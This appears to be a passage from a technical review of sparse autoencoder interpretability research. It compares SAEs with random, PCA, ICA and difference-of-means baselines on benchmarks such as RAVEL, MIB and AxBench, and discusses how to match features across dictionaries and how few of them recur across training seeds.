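One way to find a hidden backup is to ablate it twice, once with the main components intact and once after removing them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks candidates by how much their effect grows between the two tests. A backup has little effect in the first test and a large effect in the second, whereas an irrelevant component has little effect in either. The same comparison would work for SAE latents, and would help distinguish features the network does not use from those it can replace.

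## Whether trained dictionaries outperform random and simple baselines

Most of the tests so far concern single features. Someone deciding whether to train an SAE also needs to know whether its features, taken together, do better than those of a method that needs less compute or is partly random. A method may be better because its edits more reliably change behaviour in the intended way (control), because they change one attribute and leave the others alone (isolation), or because its directions are closer to the ones the network computes with. Benchmarks measure control and isolation, but researchers often also read a high score as evidence that the directions are close to the network's own.

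### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when it cannot learn some of its parts. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions on the same 500 million tokens:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
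- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide what a latent responds to stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They then used the SAEs for the RAVEL task, in which an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris. A learned mask selects which latents to copy from a city in Japan. The table gives the average of Cause and Iso over three training seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token.

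| | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |

The best-known result is in the first column, where the soft-frozen SAE does as well as the trained one. The other two columns are much less informative. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so even the fully trained SAEs barely improve on making no edit at those sites, which leaves the restricted versions little to match.

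At layer 12 the trained SAE scores 0.22 above that floor. The frozen decoder, whose directions really are random, scores only 0.05 above it, and the frozen encoder 0.14. The claim that random dictionaries do as well as trained ones therefore depends on the soft-frozen version.

The baseline that keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start is less random than it sounds. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. A unit vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still have a component of length 0.6 in a new perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can therefore raise its similarity with a feature from 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has a negligible chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or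 more with any starting direction, but an edit along a direction with a similarity of 0.6 could still change the feature a good deal.

Results from the stricter versions are harder to dismiss. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent can have a similarity of only about 0.3 to an arbitrary feature. The causal editing score fell only to 0.681, although explained variance dropped from 0.852 in the trained SAE to 0.691.

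The mask probably accounts for part of this. It is trained to select the latents, out of 73,728, that together make the edit work. Many latents that each point slightly towards the right feature may add up to a good edit even if none of them represents it. In that case, the score measures the combined effect of the selected latents, but researchers who label and steer single latents need to know the effect of each one.

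The comparison is also imprecise. At layer 12 the standard deviation across seeds was 0.049 for the trained SAE and 0.038 for the soft-frozen one, so three seeds could easily miss a difference of a few points. Across all sites, initialisations and restricted versions, the trained SAEs did significantly better at causal editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs. Noël's ablations also gave mixed results, since rare trained latents had less effect than random ones in raw KL but more per unit of edit length.

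### How far to trust the benchmark scores

This version of RAVEL belongs to SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's metrics. RAVEL's combined score was highly repeatable, averaging 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001 across five runs on the same SAE with different random seeds. The Cause score was noisier, and a difference of less than about 0.075 between two single runs would mean little. Repeatability does not show that RAVEL measures the right thing, and Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features because the test needs a real language model.

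Two other SAEBench metrics ablate latents, but they measure the effect on probes. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation uses one probe per class, such as one per profession. It ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the others.

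In the audit, both metrics' scores fell as the SAEs trained when 500 latents were ablated, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With 50 latents ablated, targeted probe perturbation scores averaged 0.094, but the scores of two runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric to evaluate SAEs.

This weakens the best interventional evidence for ICA. Liu and Han used targeted probe perturbation to compare ICA with public SAEs in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. When they ablated a small or medium number of features, ICA did better in all three models. With larger numbers, the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it. They expected this, because a large ablation removes much of ICA's smaller set of directions.

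Chanin found the metric especially noisy when few latents are ablated, which is where ICA had its advantage. The same pattern appeared in three models, which makes noise a less likely explanation, but Liu and Han warn against relying on this metric alone. The metric also doesn't measure whether ICA gives better control over what the model writes. ICA does need far less training data. Liu and Han fitted each layer on one million activations, whereas each SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

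### Finding a variable that the experimenter has specified

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller et al., 2025) measures effects on the model itself. The experimenter specifies a variable in a high-level causal model, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition, and scores each method by patching its features, much as in interchange intervention accuracy. For PCA, SAEs and the activation's raw coordinates, the benchmark learns a sparse mask that selects which features to swap.

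DAS did best throughout. Mueller and colleagues expected this because only DAS learns its features from the causal model's predictions, and they treat its score as a target for the other methods. The comparison with raw coordinates is stronger evidence against SAEs. Masks over SAE features or principal components generally did no better than masks over raw coordinates, and SAEs did worst of all the methods except full-vector patching. Single coordinates of the residual stream are unlikely to be features, so if masking them works as well as masking SAE latents, either much of the score comes from the search for a mask, or the SAE represents the variable in a form that is hard to isolate with a mask.

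There is some evidence for the second explanation. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared SAEs with supervised dictionaries built for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small. The SAEs had interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues observed two problems in the SAEs' training. A concept that affected the answer could fail to get its own feature when another concept had a slightly larger magnitude. SAEs also split some two-valued features into many small ones, which were harder to interpret and which an experimenter would have to regroup before editing.

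Other unsupervised methods can do better than SAEs on this benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduces MFA, which describes the local geometry of different regions of activation space instead of using one set of directions everywhere. With the same kind of mask, MFA beat SAEs by up to 15 points on multiple-choice questions. On Gemma it also beat PCA, but it did slightly worse than the mask over raw coordinates.

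*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the benchmark, reports further substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions. These gains are harder to interpret as better features because, as Sutter and colleagues showed, a flexible nonlinear map can supply part of the computation itself. They are still useful to someone who only wants to control the model's behaviour.

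### AxBench and its critics

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested control over longer pieces of writing. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. Supervised methods could learn each concept from 144 examples, half of which expressed it. Each method then steered the model while it responded to ordinary instructions. A second language model rated the response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean

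$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. This penalises steering that makes the model forget its task. For example, in a later experiment with the same scoring, a latent for China made Gemma answer a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with sights in Beijing. The response got full marks for the concept but a final score of zero. With a latent for alcohol, Gemma gave the correct French for "good evening" and then added a warning about drinking, which scored 1.5.

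Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for both detection and steering, was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than ReFT-r1 and difference of means at both steering and detecting concepts.

Every concept in AxBench came from the label of an SAE latent. These labels describe the text that activates a latent, which is often a poor guide to what amplifying it does. The supervised methods, by contrast, learned from examples of exactly the concept that the judge would look for. AxBench therefore tests an SAE together with its labels, and some of the gap may come from the labels. Arad and colleagues' filter, which nearly doubled the score at one layer, also suggests this.

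Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as baseball. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold $\tau$. They scored each pairing of a latent and a tag by

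$$F = \max_\tau \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

where TP counts correct predictions of the tag, FP false alarms and FN misses. The weight $w$ corrects for how common the tag is. With their settings, a false alarm for a tag found on 1% of posts counts about as much as ten misses. They reasoned that users often leave out a tag that would fit but seldom add an irrelevant one, so the tags themselves produce many apparent false alarms. In simulations, a high weight favoured thresholds at which a latent fires often in a post, which is more typical of the post's main topic than of a passing mention.

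The researchers dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best pairings, and chose a steering strength for each one. On several forums, the SAEs came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, but prompting remained better. Both the new labels and the choice of latents helped. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original automatic labels.

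This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some SAE latents can do. It does not yet support the claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen took the scores for LoRA and the other trained methods from AxBench, where those methods had to produce different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the automatic labels, probably because the tags are simpler. LoRA and difference of means might improve for the same reason, but they were not run on the tags.

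The method needs labelled posts, and anyone who has those can compute a difference of means directly. Choosing the 50 best pairings shows what the most suitable latents can do, but there may be no good latent for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The results are more encouraging for interpretation than for control. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the rating for the concept, most of the gap between steering and prompting disappeared, so the tags were fairly good predictors of what the latents would make the model write about. Removing the output score, the only step that used an intervention, made little difference. For these latents, correlation with a tag was already a good guide to their effect. The judge may even have been too strict, since it gave a latent for Spain no credit when the model wrote a code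 comment in Spanish.

### Fifteen dictionaries on the same task

These comparisons would mean less if retraining an SAE could change the result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured this in AION-1, a transformer trained on images and catalogues of galaxies. Besides the image, AION-1 receives a mask showing where the survey's software detected objects. Moving the mask by 25 pixels without changing the image typically changed the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%.

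Kendiukhov tested whether adding a vector to the activations in the middle of the network could restore the original estimate. Recovery is 0% if the estimate stays at its value with the displaced mask and 100% if it returns to its value with the correct mask. One vector was the difference between the mean activations with correct and displaced masks. For each SAE, he built another vector from the latents whose activity differed most between the two conditions. He scaled all the vectors to the same length and multiplied them by 4, a strength he had fixed in advance.

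The table shows percentage recovery for SAEs with different numbers of latents, $k$ of which are active at a time. At $k = 32$, he trained each size with three random seeds.

| | $k = 16$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 2,048 latents | 38.7 | 62.8, 63.9, 45.5 | 63.0 |
| SAE, 8,192 latents | 37.4 | 31.5, 26.0, 34.2 | 53.5 |
| SAE, 32,768 latents | 74.7 | 54.2, 69.7, 52.2 | 36.4 |
| PCA | 68.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

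The difference of means recovered 64.3% and a random vector 13.4%. All fifteen SAEs beat the random vector, so they captured something relevant, but thirteen did worse than the difference of means. Only one beat PCA with the same $k$, by 6.6 points, while changing only the seed moved recovery by as much as 18.4 points at one size. A researcher who trained a single SAE could have concluded either that SAEs beat a difference of means or that they don't.

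Reconstruction error would not have helped to pick a good SAE. The one with the lowest error, which left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, recovered 53.5%. The best one for steering left 6.7% unexplained, and only about a tenth of its latents ever fired.

Recovery also depends on the chosen strength. At strengths of 6 and above, the random vector recovered up to 48%. In a separate experiment at a strength of 8, the difference of means recovered 89% and a random vector 66%. Reporting only each method's best recovery would have made the random vector look much more effective than it was at the strength fixed in advance.

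The task suits the difference-of-means vector, because the damage to repair is the difference between two conditions and the vector is the average of that difference. Kendiukhov also chose latents by their activity rather than their measured effect, so he may have missed better ones. He tested one layer of one model, and his hardware could not repeat a training run exactly, so some of the variation between seeds may also occur between runs with the same seed. The variation is still just as much of a problem for someone who trains one SAE and tests it once.

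### Whether better scores mean truer features

Dormant pathways and compensation between components show that the effect of intervening on a feature may not reflect its role in the model's normal computation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades claims about features on a scale, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. It cites the soft-frozen SAEs as a reason not to infer from high benchmark scores that the recovered features are the ones the model uses.

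Synthetic data allow a more direct check because the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations and scored them with the spurious correlation removal benchmark. When the benchmark ablated many latents, it gave lower scores to SAEs that had recovered the true features better, although a valid benchmark should score them higher.

In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 features, even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance. If TopK SAEs recovered features as well from real activations, we would expect a trained one to beat its restricted versions by a wide margin, but in Gemma-2-2B the restricted versions stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage of TopK is specific to the simple synthetic data. Alternatively,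 recovering true features may not improve an SAE's benchmark scores. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is correct.

Perturbation curves are a way to look for true features without a benchmark task. If a network holds many overlapping features, small random disturbances should have little effect on it, because otherwise interference between features would constantly disrupt its computations. The network should respond to smaller disturbances when they lie along a direction it uses. Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B tested this by gradually rotating an early activation in a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measuring the change near the end of the network.

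The researchers built difference-of-means directions from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, using thirty matched prompts per class. These directions produced a response at much smaller angles than random directions, which were differences between unrelated activations and so a fairly demanding baseline. SAE decoder directions mostly behaved like the random ones, whether the latents were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class or chosen at random. The result also held when the researchers measured KL divergence and when they used pushes that did not preserve length.

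This result agrees with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that SAE directions in GPT-2 had no clear advantage over random directions with a realistic covariance. It is some of the more direct evidence that SAE latents are not the units the network computes with, but it covers only three broad concepts and early layers. Switching from English to Mandarin affects nearly everything the model will write, so a strong response is not surprising. A single latent may represent something much narrower, and a network could use it without responding strongly to it.

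Pushing an activation from English towards Mandarin subtracts some of the English component already in it, which may have a large effect by itself, whereas pushing in a random direction subtracts nothing in particular. An SAE might also spread the difference between the languages over many latents. To test this, one could push along the combined direction of all the latents whose activity differs between English and Mandarin. If that worked as well as pushing along the difference of means, the dictionary would contain the direction but divide it differently from the network.

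## How to tell which features are unique to one decomposition

Two decompositions can get the same benchmark score and still contain different features. An SAE that scores no better than PCA might still be worth training for a few features that PCA lacks. To test whether those features affect behaviour, an experimenter first has to separate the SAE's unique latents, which have no counterpart in PCA, from the shared ones. The number of unique latents depends heavily on what counts as a counterpart.

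### Four ways to match features

The cheapest rule compares decoder directions. For a feature $f$ and the directions $b_1, \dots, b_m$ of the other decomposition, compute

$$s(f) = \max_j \cos(f, b_j)$$

and call $f$ shared if $s(f)$ reaches a threshold, often 0.7. Several features can match the same direction under this rule. If one SAE has a single latent for legal language and another has separate latents for contracts, courts and statutes, all three may count as shared.

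One-to-one assignment prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the latents of two dictionaries to maximise their total similarity, using each latent once. It would match the legal latent to one of the three narrow latents and leave the other two with poor partners. Either answer is defensible, since the three narrow latents overlap with the broad one but also make distinctions that it can't. The choice matters little for SAEs of equal size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules produced almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. The choice matters much more when the decompositions differ in size. If PCA has 768 components and an SAE has 16,384 latents, one-to-one assignment leaves at least 15,616 SAE latents unmatched, whatever they represent.

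Cosines should also be compared with a chance baseline, because the highest of thousands of random cosines is well above zero. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived this baseline from the statistics of random unit vectors. In a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, the average best cosine between trained dictionaries levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30.

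Geometry can also keep cosines low. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a direction with few nonzero entries can't have a high cosine with one spread evenly over all the coordinates, even if both represent the same feature. If $d$ of the $n$ entries are nonzero, the cosine is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. This limit is 0.036 for a single coordinate out of 768, so a cosine threshold would make nearly every SAE latent look unique compared with individual coordinates.

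A third rule is to run both decompositions on the same text and correlate the features' activities. This works even between different language models, whose coordinates are unrelated, and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr et al., 2024) uses it for that purpose. But two features that always occur together in the test text will look identical, even if they write different directions. Two features with similar directions can also look different because they fire on different tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one latent that fires on digits in base64 text and another that fires on the other base64 characters. They never fire on the same character, but they promote nearly the same next tokens and have similar directions.

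The fourth rule treats features as the same if ablating them on the same prompts changes the logits in the same way. This rule is closest to the purpose of causal validation, but it would merge the two base64 latents, and Hoang and colleagues found that many latents have no consistent effect to compare. It is also circular if the aim is to learn whether unique features have unusual effects, because the rule uses those effects to pick the unique features. For that question, the experimenter should sort features without using their effects.

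### Why PCA components need splitting

An SAE latent's activity is zero or positive, while a principal component's score can have either sign. Suppose an SAE has one latent for the past tense, with direction $(1, 0)$, and one for the future tense, with direction $(-1, 0)$. PCA can represent both with the component $(1, 0)$, which scores positive on the past and negative on the future. The future latent has a cosine of −1 with that component, so it looks unique. Ignoring the sign fixes this under the best-cosine rule, but one-to-one assignment could still match the component to only one of the two latents.

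The solution is to split each component $u$, with score $s$, into two one-sided features:

$$s\,u = \max(s, 0)\,u + \max(-s, 0)\,(-u)$$

Splitting each PCA component into a positive and a negative half loses no information, and it turns 768 components into 1,536 features that behave more like SAE latents. ICA components need to be split in the same way. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability of SAE latents with that of random directions and single coordinates, they set the negative activations of those directions to zero, which discards one half of each. Some of the halves may mean very little, though. PCA subtracts the mean first, so a negative score may only show that a concept is weaker than average.

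Comparisons between two SAEs should keep the sign of the cosine similarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses absolute cosines, which treat opposite directions as identical. But in Bal's toy network, latents with a nearly perfect absolute cosine to a feature never fired for it because they pointed in the opposite direction.

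### How a threshold misleads

Suppose the baseline has the single direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and an SAE has a latent with direction $f = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Their cosine is 0.8, so $f$ counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, $L = h_2$, then steering with $5f$ raises $L$ by 3, while steering with any multiple of the baseline direction leaves $L$ unchanged. The latent's effect comes entirely from its second component, which the baseline lacks, so an experimenter who excluded the latent as shared would miss that effect.

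Suppose the baseline contains all three coordinate axes and $f$ is $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$. Its cosine with each axis is 0.58, so it counts as unique. But adding $1/\sqrt{3}$ of each axis gives $f$ exactly, so the baseline can produce the same effect in any network, even though it has no single unit for $f$.

Real SAEs seem to contain many latents that combine simpler features. The sparsity penalty encourages this, because representing a blue square with one latent is sparser than using one for blue and another for squares. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) looked for these combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions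 for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 classifies combinations of directions almost arbitrarily. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it just counts as shared, while an equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.577 with each and counts as unique.

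### Splitting a feature into a shared part and a remainder

Both mistakes come from giving the whole feature one label. The alternative is to divide it. Let the columns of $B$ be the baseline directions, assumed linearly independent. The combination of them closest to $f$ minimises $\|f - Bc\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $B^\top(f - Bc) = 0$, and so

$$f_S = B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top f, \qquad f_R = f - f_S$$

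The shared part $f_S$ is the part of $f$ that the baseline directions can express together, and the remainder $f_R$ is perpendicular to all of them. The experimenter then runs three interventions, adding $\alpha f_S$, $\alpha f_R$ and $\alpha f$ to the activation, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength or, in an ablation or patch, the change in the latent's activity. For $L = h_2$ and $\alpha = 5$, the two examples give the following results.

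| Feature | Baseline | Best cosine | Label at 0.7 | Effect of shared part | Effect of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | shared | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | all three axes | 0.58 | unique | 2.9 | 0 |

In a linear network, the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole feature, but in a real network they may not. Any difference means that the two parts interact.

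The parts should keep their natural lengths and be scaled by the same $\alpha$, because stretching a short remainder to length one would push much harder along it than the latent does. A suitable control is a random vector that has the remainder's length and is perpendicular to the baseline. Even a remainder that has a larger effect than this control might act through a dormant pathway, so the other checks are still needed.

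The bigger problem is that if the other decomposition's directions span the whole activation space, then $f_S = f$ and the remainder is zero for every feature, as it would be for random noise. Any $n$ linearly independent directions span an $n$-dimensional space. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, so a full set of principal components always spans the space, and an SAE with thousands of latents almost certainly does too.

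The experimenter therefore has to limit the baseline to $k$ directions, such as the top $k$ principal components or the $k$ latents closest to $f$. For an SAE baseline, a sensible $k$ is the number of latents it normally uses per token, since it could not ordinarily combine more than that. The remainder then contains what $k$ baseline directions can't express. The full baseline might still be able to express it, so it's worth repeating the test with several values of $k$.

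Selecting the closest directions also makes chance matches more likely. Ten random directions in 768 dimensions capture 1.3% of a feature's squared length on average, but the ten closest out of 16,384 random directions capture roughly 14%. Repeating the selection with a random dictionary shows how much of the shared part comes from choosing the closest directions.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

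To test whether larger SAEs find new features or only finer versions of those in smaller SAEs, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 to sort a larger SAE's latents into novel latents, which have no close match in the smaller SAE, and reconstruction latents, which refine something the smaller SAE already has.

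They then checked the sorting by adding each latent to the smaller SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error. It is easy to see why this should work. If the smaller SAE leaves an error $e$, adding a latent with activity $z$ and unit direction $d$ changes the squared error to

$$\|e - z\,d\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2z\,(d \cdot e) + z^2$$

Ignoring a tiny change in the bias, adding the latent reduces the error only if $d \cdot e$ is greater than $z/2$, so the smaller SAE must be missing more than half of what the latent would add. If the smaller SAE already represents the feature, $d \cdot e$ is close to zero and the error grows by about $z^2$, because the reconstruction now includes the feature twice.

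Moving latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768 tended to lower the error if they were below the threshold and raise it if they were above. Adding all the novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent fires than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

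Reconstruction latents have to be swapped rather than added. Leask and colleagues linked each latent in one SAE to every latent in the other whose cosine similarity with it was above the threshold, then swapped whole linked groups. A swap might replace one broad latent with two narrow ones, or two simple latents with several combinations. The swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents. Most swaps raised the reconstruction error, but on average the error fell slightly.

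The 0.7 threshold isn't universal. For two public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, added latents stopped helping nearer 0.4. Using GPT-2's 0.7 threshold there would mislabel many refinements as novel, so it is better to set the threshold with a stitching test on the dictionaries being compared.

Stitching shows that a latent adds information to a reconstruction, but later layers may not use that information. An experimenter could turn stitching into a causal test by running the model on the stitched reconstruction and measuring how far its predictions move towards the original ones.

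### How few features recur across seeds

All these comparisons can find unique features even when both decompositions come from the same method. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and called a feature shared if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

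Only 42% of the latents were shared between SAEs, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Matching each latent to the one with the highest cosine similarity, instead of requiring one-to-one matches, hardly changed the result. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve suggested that some latents would still have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained.

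Some unmatched latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. So a clear label doesn't show that a second training run would find the same latent.

Other studies report very different rates, partly because they use different SAEs and rules. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens.

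| Study | What they compared | Rule | Latents with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | ReLU SAEs of equal size, GPT-2 | best cosine | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK SAEs, GPT-2 | best cosine | about 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK SAEs, Pythia-160M | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK SAEs, Llama 3 8B | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | BatchTopK SAEs, 50 million against 500 million tokens, Gemma-2-2B | encoder and decoder | 29% |

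With only 5 million tokens, the last figure dropped to 2.2%, even though the encoder and decoder matchings still chose the same partner for 67% of latents. Agreement on a partner is therefore a much weaker result than a close match. In one pair that both matchings chose, the latent in one SAE was for medical words and the latent in the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

Song and colleagues tuned TopK SAEs for consistency on Pythia-160M and reached an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions. This is more optimistic than the 42% but doesn't contradict it, because an average is a looser measure than a cutoff that both encoder and decoder must pass, and their SAEs were half the size. They also found TopK more consistent than ReLU, whereas Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues all found the opposite. The rate evidently depends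 on the training settings, so it isn't safe to reuse a rate from another study.

A latent can also be correct even if it doesn't recur. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other with only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each SAE had several good candidates for the same feature, and different runs learned different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that the latents that seldom recur lie in subspaces that do recur.

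### What to compare a count of unique features with

Any claim that features are unique to one decomposition should at least be checked against a second run of the same method with a different seed, matched by the same rule and threshold. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, 58% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in another SAE that differed only in its seed. If the rate were similar in a new setting, we would learn almost nothing about ICA from finding that 60% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in it.

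Leask and colleagues found that 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in their second-smallest SAE had no close match in the smallest. Between SAEs of equal size, only about 6% of latents had no close match, so most of the 43% reflects the difference in size rather than the random seed. Comparing an SAE with PCA also confounds size with method. Training another SAE with as many latents as PCA has one-sided components would help to separate the two.

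The second run must start from different weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, so agreement among them may overstate how well features recur. Ghosh and colleagues' results may have the same problem, since two of their three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated.

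Comparing against new runs of the SAE also helps with individual latents. If a latent has no counterpart in PCA but reappears in most new runs, it is a good candidate for something that SAEs find and PCA doesn't. If it is missing from both PCA and the new runs, its absence from PCA is no evidence of an advantage for SAEs, because SAEs usually miss it too. Two runs are enough to estimate how often latents reappear overall, but judging a single latent requires more, since many that were missing from Paulo and Belrose's second SAE appeared in one of the next seven.

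## Whether unique features have effects that shared features lack

Matching separates unique features from shared ones, but it doesn't show whether the unique ones affect the model in ways the shared ones can't. Most of the direct evidence comes from SAEs that differ only in their random seed. This evidence can show how much a model depends on features that a second dictionary lacks, but not whether SAEs find causes that PCA or ICA miss.

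### Latents that almost no other run finds

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of their other training runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. At layer 7 of GPT-2, about half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

They then masked groups of latents by setting their activities to zero, ran GPT-2 on what remained of the reconstruction, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, so comparing groups of equal size would have been unfair. They therefore masked four unstable latents for every stable one, drawing both groups at random ten times for each group size. Even so, masking many unstable latents raised the next-token loss only modestly, while masking far fewer stable ones raised it much more.

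The four-to-one ratio more than offsets the difference in firing frequency, since the rates of four unstable latents add up to 0.72%. But it doesn't equalise firing strength, and more of the stable latents fire very strongly. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from larger edits. Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control, comparing their task latents with random sets of the same size, matched for firing frequency and strength.

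Stable and unstable latents also detect different kinds of things. Descriptions of unstable latents often concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while those of stable latents more often concern phrases, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Part of the gap in damage may arise because word fragments are less useful for predicting text.

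Gerasimov and colleagues also tested what a dictionary loses without its unstable latents. They pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the pool. After brief tuning, an SAE built from the latents most likely to reappear explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the latents least likely to reappear explained less variance than a randomly initialised SAE given the same amount of tuning. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't require many latents that appear in only one run. But such latents have some use, because tuning moved some of the reproducible latents towards directions that reappear less often.

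### Different latents in the same subspace

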